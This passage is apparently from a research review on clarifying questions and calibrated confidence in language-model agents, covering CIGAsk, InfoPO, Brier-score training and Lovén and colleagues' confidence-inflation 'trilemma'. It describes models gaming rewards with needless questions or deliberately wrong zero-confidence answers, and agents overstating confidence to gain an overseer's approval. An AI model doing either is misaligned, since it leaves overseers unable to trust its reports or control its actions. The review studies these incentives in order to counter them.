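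Something like this may have happened in the kitchen. REVOIR stopped after about two questions, although the penalty for each was only 0.0005 and five or six preferences usually mattered. Either its one-step estimate left out the benefit of asking several questions, or it was too confident about the preferences it hadn't asked about. The results don't show which. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also say that the method isn't designed to fully mix questions with actions, so it can't yet handle cases where an agent discovers halfway through a job that the request was unclear.

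### When the model misjudges its own uncertainty

The calculation depends on the weights in step 2, which are a language model's own judgements. Suppose the model gives the sales report a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6. If the first email is final, the model will value acting at 0.95 and asking at 0.9, so it will send the file without asking, though the true expected value of doing so is 0.6. If a mistake would do harm worth −5, the model would still ask at a stated probability of 0.95, but not at 0.99.

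Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give some reason to worry about this. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline using only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared late. They measured confidence in the agent's success, not in its reading of a request, but REVOIR relies on the same kind of self-assessment.

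The true intention may also be missing from the list, the danger MacKay warned about. Because the same language model proposes the intentions, weights them, simulates the user and scores its own draft replies, one misunderstanding can affect every step. If the model doesn't have information about the 1994 remake, it won't include that film among the possible intentions, and it will have no reason to ask which film the user means.

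## CIGAsk: training a model with a reward for informative questions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a language model when a question is needed and which question to ask. REVOIR, by contrast, gets useful questions from a language model without changing the model.

The main test of CIGAsk is PACIFIC, a set of requests about financial tables and text. About 16% of the requests are ambiguous. For example, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" is ambiguous because the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the correct answer is 73,260. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user and is given the user's intended meaning.

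### Models that never ask or always ask

A model can make two kinds of mistake here. It over-asks if it questions the user about a clear request, and under-asks if it answers an ambiguous one without a question. Li and colleagues compared several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba:

| Version | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
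| Told to ask first, then answer | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Told to choose at each turn (ReAct) | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

F1, the answer score, measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, and is 1 for a perfect match. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Prompted models also asked vague questions. In the carryforward example, one model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028, which was wrong.

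The fine-tuned version had trained on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, but it never asked one in the test. CIGAsk starts from this version.

### The three parts of the reward

The reward for one attempt at a request is

reward = answer score + α × (information gain of each question, added up) + bonus

where α is 0.3. To measure the information gain, a frozen copy of the model estimates how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

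IG = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

The system limits this to between −0.5 and 2. At the upper limit, the reply has made the correct answer about 7.4 times as probable. The correct answer is known during training, so the system can measure how far the actual reply moved the frozen model towards it, whereas expected information gain averages over possible replies. A reply that has no bearing on the answer adds no reward, however much it reveals about the user.

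The bonus depends on a label that says whether the request is ambiguous:

| | Asks at least once | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.2. The model in training asks which period the user means, hears "as of December 31, 2019", and the probability rises to 0.8. The information gain is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, which adds 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.42 to the reward. Other attempts at the same request would earn less:

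| Attempt | Answer score | Information gain × 0.3 | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.72 |
| Answers at once, guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks for "more context", answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Answers at once, guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The model makes five attempts at each request, and training makes the better ones more likely. Training compares the attempts by answer score and bonus, and applies the result to everything the model wrote. It compares information gains separately and credits each gain only to the question that produced it, so a useless question gets less credit than a useful one in the same conversation. The totals in the table show which behaviour the reward favours, but not how strongly each attempt changes the model.

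The bonus also favours asking, because the model earns nothing extra for correctly not asking. If a request is ambiguous with probability q, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q), and not asking earns −0.3q, so asking earns more whenever q is above one third. If not asking on a clear request also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half. Comparing each attempt only with other attempts at the same request can weaken this bias, so this bias may not fully explain why CIGAsk asks too often.

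### Why the scoring model is frozen

If the model in training scored its own questions, the scores would change as it learned. The measured gain could grow because the model got worse at answering without the reply. When Li and colleagues tried this version, the answer score dropped to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

Freezing may not always be necessary. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of AI customer service agents, and let it score itself. Its reward was how much the probability it gave to the user's true goal rose after the user's reply. This rise tended to grow during training, while the probability before the reply only fluctuated, so the model wasn't just getting worse without the reply. Across five different agents, the trained model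 raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task.

### What each part contributed

Li and colleagues also trained versions of CIGAsk without one or both of the rewards for asking:

| Version | Answer score | Answer score when it asked | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
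| No bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The two rewards for asking produced a little under a quarter of the improvement over answering directly. Fine-tuning raised the answer score from 0.312 to 0.581, reinforcement learning on the answer score alone raised it to 0.683, and adding the two rewards raised it by another 0.112.

The bonus mainly affects how often the model asks, while the information gain mainly affects how useful its questions are. Without the information gain, a smaller version with three billion parameters asked about as often, but its answers after asking scored close to zero. Without the bonus, about twice as many of the larger model's questions failed. The model often wrote the user's reply itself or restated the request without asking anything.

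Asking questions on 26% of clear requests produces many unnecessary questions, because most requests are clear. If 16% of the 1,952 test requests were ambiguous, the model asked questions on roughly 270 ambiguous requests and 430 clear ones, so about three in five of the requests it questioned were already clear. The same method worked much better on Google's Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

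Each result comes from a single training run, so some differences may be due to chance. With a bonus of 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, the answer score was about 0.70, lower than with no bonus. Differences of a few hundredths in this score are therefore weak evidence. The bonus's effect on how often the model asks about ambiguous requests, 87% compared with 17%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

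The model remained selective outside PACIFIC, asking a question in response to 6% of the requests in one set of general knowledge questions and 9% in another. It hadn't trained on either set. For example, when a user wanted to know who won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year they meant.

### Training with an impatient user

CIGAsk's bonus is the same for one question as for three, so it doesn't encourage the model to ask fewer questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tried another approach in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They made the simulated user stop answering questions from an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator.

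They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a user's request. The assistant, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, could ask one question per hidden detail before it wrote the final description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the description contained. An impatient user stopped answering at a random point, with

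P(stops by question b) = (b / B)^1.5

where B is the number of questions the assistant may ask. With ten questions, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth, so later questions are more likely to be the last. Pranav M R and colleagues expected this to teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first.

Training with an impatient user had no clear benefit. In tests with an impatient user, the assistant trained with an impatient user recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, and one trained with a patient user recovered 69.1%. One possible reason is that the reward counted every detail equally, so the assistant had little to gain from asking about one before another.

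With a patient test user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details, and the model trained with a patient user recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking rather than better guessing.

When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. During training, they always asked until the questions or the user's patience ran out, so they never practised deciding when to stop.

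Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained assistant with 76 people, who described a picture they could see and answered questions for as long as they liked. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The final images were also slightly closer to the original. But the average question was 21 words longer, and people and the assistant exchanged more words in total. A model can fit more into each question if the reward limits the number of questions but ignores their length.

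### Training only the choice between asking and answering

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) separates deciding whether to ask from writing the question. In its simulated shop, a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view. At each turn, a frozen language model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a small trained component called BACE chooses between them.

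The system gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1. If the system thinks its answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering immediately is 2p − 1. Asking a question that reveals the correct answer first would give it 0.9, so it should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. As with REVOIR, there is no bonus for asking.

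The untrained Qwen model asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases and asked none in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart. It earned 0.486 per case, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking.

| Method | Average reward | Asks the right number of questions and answers correctly, when three or more are needed |
|---|---|---|
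| Imitates ideal questioning | 0.938 | 47.9% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.926 | 25.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 56.2% |

Training the imitating model further with standard reinforcement learning made it worse. In one of the five runs, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed at least two. BACE avoided this, but its average reward was almost the same as that of the model it started from.

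The task also made it easy to decide when to ask, because every system received a list of the objects the customer might mean, and for a clear request the list had only one. In over 99% of its decisions, BACE followed the simple rule of asking while more than one object remained. An assistant that helps with open-ended requests has no such list.

### Earning the reward with needless questions

CIGAsk's bonus gives 0.3 for any question, even a vague one, about an ambiguous request. The information gain is supposed to make specific questions worth more, but that depends on how the user replies. Deng and colleagues found that if a simulated user reveals the goal in response to generic questions, the model can collect the reward without learning to ask well. They therefore trained with a strict simulated user who gives information only when a question is specific and relevant.

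Li and colleagues similarly use a simulated user that answers only the one thing asked and never gives a figure from the table, since otherwise the model could ask for the answer. If the model asks for more details, the user replies, "What specifically do you need?"

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question by how much the user's reply changes the probability of the model's next action, whether or not that action is right. This information reward doesn't need a correct answer, but the model could exploit it by asking broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?", which can bring long replies that change the next action a lot. To prevent this, InfoPO also rewards success at the task, and reduces the weight of the information reward when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail.

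With this safeguard, specific questions received an average information reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for generic ones. Without it, the averages were 0.24 for specific questions and 0.27 for generic ones, and conversations grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

Rewards for questions that merely look good are easier to exploit. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a 2026 paper on training models to talk like people, used a small language model as the judge, and the models learned to add superfluous clarifying questions to raise their scores. The paper reports that this worked less well on a much stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Asking What Matters* rewarded coding agents for questions that the user could answer. It also penalised questions that were too similar to each other, because a generic question may be answerable for almost any task.

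Scoring only the finished task would avoid some of these problems, but *Asking What Matters* found that it would take too much computation, because every set of questions would need a full run of up to 30 steps. A failed run also wouldn't show which question caused the failure.

### When there is no correct answer to check

CIGAsk needs a correct answer, an ambiguity label and a simulated user who knows what they meant. PACIFIC supplies the answer, the label and the intended meaning that the simulated user relies on. All three requirements are much harder to meet for questions about values.

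Suppose someone asks an assistant how to divide an inheritance between their children. No table contains the right answer, and if the developer used the answer most people prefer in its place, the reward could penalize a good question. For example, the frozen model gives equal shares a probability of 0.7, and the assistant asks whether any child has special needs. The user says that one does and should get more, and the probability of equal shares falls to 0.2. The information gain is ln(0.2 / 0.7) = −1.25, which the lower limit raises to −0.5, so the assistant's reward falls by 0.15 even though the question revealed what this user wants.

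The rule against asking for the answer also stops working in the inheritance case. In PACIFIC, the user doesn't know the figure, so a question can only clarify the request, but here the user's own view is a large part of the answer. "How do you want to divide it?" might have the highest information gain of any question, but it would leave the user to solve the problem alone.

The ambiguity labels reflect the judgement of the people who wrote them. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on them may serve some groups of users worse than others if those groups phrase requests differently. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) replaces the labels with disagreement between language models. Five models answer the same request, the system groups answers with similar meanings, and it treats the request as ambiguous if the entropy across the groups is high enough. Another model separately judges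 whether essential information is missing. If the two methods disagree, a further model decides.

On three sets of test requests, the resulting system correctly decided whether to ask in 82%, 87% and 65% of cases. On the hardest set, models trained with only one of the two signals were right about half the time. Yang and colleagues point out that models can agree on an answer even when essential information is missing. This is a particular risk with values, because models trained on similar text may all make the same assumption about what people want. Li and colleagues suggest using disagreement between one model's own answers. That would require the model's uncertainty to be reliable, which is what rewards for stated confidence aim to achieve.

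The simulated user also has to represent the person accurately. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a three-billion-parameter model, CIGAsk's answer score fell to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the small model's reply matched the intended meaning in only one. When the question was which expense the user meant, its reply was research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A seven-billion-parameter model got all eight right, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

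That check was possible because each simulated user had one written intention. A person dividing an inheritance may still be undecided, or may change their mind while answering. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had a fixed picture to describe, whereas real users may be unsure of their preferences, change them, or want the assistant to make some decisions. Developers could write invented users with explicit values, as Patel and colleagues did for breakfast preferences, but a model trained on them would learn to ask about the values its developers had thought to write down.

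## Rewarding a model for reporting its own uncertainty

CIGAsk rewards a model for asking useful questions, but the developers must know beforehand which requests are ambiguous. Another approach is to reward the model for accurately stating the probability that it is right. The model, or a person overseeing it, can then use that probability to decide when to ask for help.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

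In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers train and test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance.

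Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits that it doesn't know the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. The guesser scores 64 and the honest model 60, although the guesser also made 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't remove the guesser's advantage while the main tests still penalize uncertainty. They want the main tests to be scored differently, and also argue for this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

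The simplest solution is a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested rewards of this kind and found that moderate ones could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But the model learns only to judge whether its confidence is above 50%. It has no reason to distinguish an answer it is 51% sure of from one it is 99% sure of, and that difference matters to a user deciding whether to rely on the answer.

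### A score that rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which an honest report earns the best expected score. If the honest report is the only one that does so, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. If r is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

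−(r − o)²

Suppose the true probability is p. Then the expected score is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

= −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on r. The first term is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so honest reporting gives the highest expected score. For example, a model that is 70% sure of an answer has an expected score of −0.21 if it reports 70%, −0.25 if it reports 50% and −0.30 if it reports 100%.

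Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between r and o, rather than its square, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. It would learn to report 100% for anything it considered more likely than not.

The Brier score needs an outcome to check the forecast against. For a factual question, the outcome is the correct answer. If an assistant puts a 60% probability on the user meaning the sales report, it can be scored once the user confirms which report they meant. If the user hasn't made up their mind, there is no outcome to check the forecast against, as with CIGAsk.

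### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models to give an answer, write an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the best the model can do is report q = p, which gives an expected reward of

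p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model also has a reason to find the answer most likely to be correct.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier term alone, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. The model can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

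The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also strictly proper, but it has no lower limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer would be worth

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0, would beat a real attempt with an even chance of success. Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed the model to give an invalid answer with zero confidence if it was really unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always did so and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. But the logarithmic score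 did not cause this collapse on ordinary factual questions.

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from different paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0 in the table means perfect calibration.

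| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model, with a separate classifier judging its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

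The calibration term barely reduced accuracy. In a similar experiment with maths problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A fixed reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" reduced it to 0.31.

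The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. An average error of 0.21 is large for anyone relying on the model's reported confidence, and the model sometimes reported high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. The improvement also varied between models. On HotpotQA, the same method reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo 2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. The model rewarded only for correct answers gave nearly every answer a confidence of 85% to 100%. On one set of common-sense questions, about 90% of its answers were right, so it appeared well calibrated. But if a model's confidence is always 90%, its user can't use it to decide which answers to check.

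Developers can use the Brier score without reinforcement learning. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models directly on the probabilities the models gave to each confidence level from 0 to 100. Averaged over five datasets, the calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

### Comparing scoring rules for forecasters

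Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes, but the rules penalise mistakes differently. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores better than one of 1%, and a forecast of 59% scores better than one of 50%. The first gap is about twice the second under the Brier score, and about 14 times the second under the logarithmic score. This affects what a model learns because training, as with CIGAsk, favours the attempts at a question that score better than the rest.

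Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested five rules by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to predict news events. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on India before March 2026. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date and trained on 7,076 questions. On 965 new questions, the results were:

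| Training reward | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses errors at low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses errors near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Every rule improved the forecasts, and the gap between the best and worst rules was much smaller than the best rule's gain over the original model. The Brier-trained model had a very slightly lower Brier penalty than the log-trained one, but this order reversed when Turtel and colleagues averaged over three training runs of each. The log-trained model remained better calibrated and its forecasts varied less at random, but the Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information about what would happen. Someone who averages many forecasts might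 prefer the Brier-trained model, because averaging cancels much of the random variation.

The logarithmic score was safe here because a forecaster can't choose which event it is judged on. In Damani and colleagues' toy task, the model chose both its answer and its confidence, so it could pick an answer that was certain to be wrong.

### When stated confidence buys permission to act

So far, the stated confidence has affected only the model's score. People would also like to use it to decide what an AI agent may do. For example, a coding agent might have to state its confidence before changing shared code, and go ahead alone only if the figure is high enough. Since a low figure then works as a request for help, the agent can avoid asking by overstating its confidence.

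Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that honesty is no longer optimal if the agent also gains from acting. In their model, the agent knows its true chance of success p and reports r. An overseer then approves the action with probability q(r). Leaving out the part of the Brier score that r can't affect, the agent's payoff is

−w_C (r − p)² + w_A R q(r)

Here R is the task reward, which the agent gets only if the overseer approves. In the payoff, w_C is the weight on calibration and w_A is the weight on acting alone.

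Suppose the chance of approval rises in a straight line, q(r) = a + br. At the best report, the slope of the payoff is zero:

−2w_C (r − p) + w_A R b = 0

r = p + w_A R b / (2w_C)

The agent therefore overstates its confidence by w_A R b / (2w_C) for every p, except where this would take its stated confidence above 100%. For example, if w_C is 1, w_A R is 0.2 and the chance of approval equals the stated confidence (so b = 1), the overstatement is 0.1, and an agent that is 60% sure says 70%. If the chance of approval follows a smooth curve instead of a straight line, the same formula is roughly right with b replaced by the curve's slope at p, provided the reward for acting is small.

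An overseer who knew the weights could subtract ten points from most of these reports. But a straight-line approval rule separates good actions from bad ones poorly. In this example, an action with a 30% chance of success would still go ahead 40% of the time. Making the chance of approval the same for every report would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but then the reports would have no effect on what the agent may do.

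### An agent that is 60% sure and needs to be 80% sure

Most approval rules would probably use a threshold. Suppose the overseer approves any action with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, and the agent's true confidence is 0.6. Claiming 0.8 costs it

w_C (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 w_C

so it gains by exaggerating whenever w_A R is greater than 0.04 w_C. To keep this agent honest, the calibration weight would have to be at least 25 times the reward for acting. With w_C = 1 and a reward for acting of 0.1, its options compare as follows.

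| Stated confidence | Penalty for exaggerating | Reward for acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The best report is exactly 0.8, since a higher figure increases the penalty and gains nothing. An overseer would see a cluster of reports just above the threshold. An agent that was only 40% sure would still report its confidence honestly, because claiming 0.8 would incur a penalty of 0.16.

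The overseer can respond by raising the threshold. If the reward for acting were 0.01, a threshold of 0.9 would approve only actions with at least an 80% chance of success. Agents that are 80% to 90% sure would claim 90%, and those below 80% would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain, so the overseer would make the right decisions even though some of the reports were dishonest. In general, the threshold has to exceed the real standard by √(w_A R / w_C). With a reward of 0.1, the threshold would have to be above 100%, and even an agent that was only 70% sure would gain by claiming certainty.

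Detecting the exaggeration takes many observations, because even an accurate estimate of 80% will be followed by failure one time in five. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 0.2 with at most a 5% chance of either a false alarm or a miss. For an inflation of 0.05, the same bound gives about 2,400 outcomes.

### The trilemma and its assumptions

Lovén and colleagues' main theorem says that an agent can't always combine three things: choosing the most useful action (helpfulness), reporting its true chance of success (calibration) and acting without human approval (autonomy). For the agent that is 60% sure and faces a threshold of 80%, giving up each one looks like this:

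| What it gives up | What it does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | States 60% and leaves the decision to a person |
| Calibration | States 80% and acts |
| Helpfulness | Chooses a safer, less useful action that it can honestly rate above 80% |

In this setup, the impossibility follows almost immediately, because an agent that honestly reports 60% can't pass a test that requires 80%. The formulas for when an agent would exaggerate, and by how much, are more informative.

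The theorem requires that some of the agent's best actions fall below the overseer's standard, so there would be no conflict if the agent were reliable enough at everything or the overseer approved everything. The agent must also gain from approval to have an incentive to exaggerate. Damani and colleagues' reward avoids the problem because a correct answer earns the same reward whatever confidence the model states.

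"Calibration" is also stricter here than in most tests, because the stated confidence must equal the true chance of success on every task. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on half its tasks and 95% on the rest. If it always says 82.5%, its reports match its overall success rate and pass the 80% threshold every time. It would get a perfect score on most calibration tests, and under that looser standard the impossibility would no longer hold. But the overseer could no longer tell the risky tasks from the safe ones, which is the same problem as with the model that always said 90%.

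Lovén and colleagues also assume in their model that the agent knows its exact chance of success, that the overseer doesn't, and that a single overseer sets the approval rule beforehand. The model covers one decision at a time, without conversation. They argue that training favours whichever reports earn more reward, not that a language model consciously works out how much to exaggerate.

Whether training would find the exaggerated report depends on the approval rule. With a smooth approval curve, even a small exaggeration benefits the agent, so training in small steps leads it away from the honest report. With a sharp threshold, the table above shows that moving from the honest report of 0.6 to 0.7 makes the agent worse off, so a training method that tries only small changes could stay at 0.6. One that explores more widely would find the reward at 0.8.

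### Testing the prediction in 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory by selecting among a model's answers rather than training the model. Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 arithmetic, factual and coding questions up to 32 times each. A program then chose the answer with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier score with a bonus for passing a confidence threshold. The researchers tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

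The experiment measured confidence by the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, because the model's stated confidence varied too little to be useful. In an earlier version of the experiment, the stated confidence was 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest.

All five predictions held. Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the penalty was 41% higher than with no bonus. On questions where the model's success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. That share was only 19% when the program had a single answer or chose among the answers at random, so the payoff caused the clustering. Confidence inflation grew with the bonus but levelled off once the bonus was as large as the calibration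 weight. This fits the theory, because an agent has no reason to report a confidence far above the threshold.

The predicted concentration of inflation on hard questions is weaker evidence. The same pattern appeared when the program chose at random, because the model was already overconfident on hard questions. Lovén and colleagues also revised two of the five statistical tests they had initially specified, though they published both versions.

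Lovén and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi, each with nine billion parameters, and all five predictions held again. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but the replication has the same main limitation. A program that gives a bonus for passing a threshold will naturally pick answers that pass it. The experiment shows that the bonus outweighs the Brier score when the program chooses among real model answers, but not that a model would learn to exaggerate during training, which they leave to future work.

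### Commitment, separate roles and random decisions

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies that keep reports honest by giving up some of the agent's autonomy. The first is commitment, in which the overseer fixes which tasks the agent may do alone before it reports anything. The agent must hand over the rest, including any task where its true confidence is below the threshold, to a person or a more capable system. But the agent would still gain by exaggerating its confidence, so something has to enforce the arrangement, and checking honesty from outcomes is slow. The remedy also fails if the person taking over approves whatever the agent suggests.

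The second remedy is to have one part of the system, the actor, choose the action and another part, the critic, report the chance of success. The critic's reward depends only on the accuracy of its report, not on whether the overseer approves the action. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the critic needs as much information about the action's prospects as the actor has. If the critic makes small errors, some risky actions whose chance of success is just below the threshold will be approved. In the basic version, nobody does the tasks that the critic blocks.

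The separate classifier in Damani and colleagues' experiment resembles such a critic. It was trained to predict whether another model's answers were correct, and it was not rewarded for their being correct. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the model trained to judge itself, and it required training and running a second large model. These drawbacks may be acceptable when approval depends on the confidence estimate.

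An older remedy comes from research on forecasters whose predictions influence decisions. As Lovén and colleagues recount, Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this influence can give forecasters a reason to misreport. Chen, Kash and colleagues found in 2014 that a decision-maker can remove that reason by choosing at random, giving every possible action some chance, and adjusting the scores to compensate. For example, if an action had a 5% chance of being chosen and is taken, the decision-maker multiplies the forecaster's score for it by 20. The score for each action then has the same weight on average, however much the forecast changed the action's chance of being chosen.

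Applied to the approval problem, this would mean dividing the reward for acting by the chance of approval:

q(r) × w_A R / q(r) = w_A R

The expected reward for acting would then be the same for every report, so only the Brier score would influence what the agent says. Lovén and colleagues rule this out because, in their model, the agent's reward comes from the task itself and the overseer can't rescale it. A developer who controls the whole training reward might be able to rescale it. But the formula works only if every report has some chance of approval, so the overseer would sometimes have to let the agent act even when it honestly says that it will probably fail.

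## Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

Letting an agent sometimes act against its own warning is a poor remedy if one failure could be permanent. Many learning algorithms carry a similar risk because they learn what works by trying everything. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a mentor to show it what they would do in the current situation. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a car crash.

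### Why trial and error fails

Theorists usually judge a learner by its average regret, how much worse it does per step than a reference policy. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has very low average regret. That may be good enough for recommending films, but a surgical robot can't make up for a fatal cut by operating well afterwards.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that has two actions. One leads to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. On its own, the agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it can't go back. Some earlier theories avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from where it is now. By that measure, an agent in Hell is a success, because none of its remaining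 actions is better than any other. An agent with a mentor could ask which action to take.

### Acting or asking

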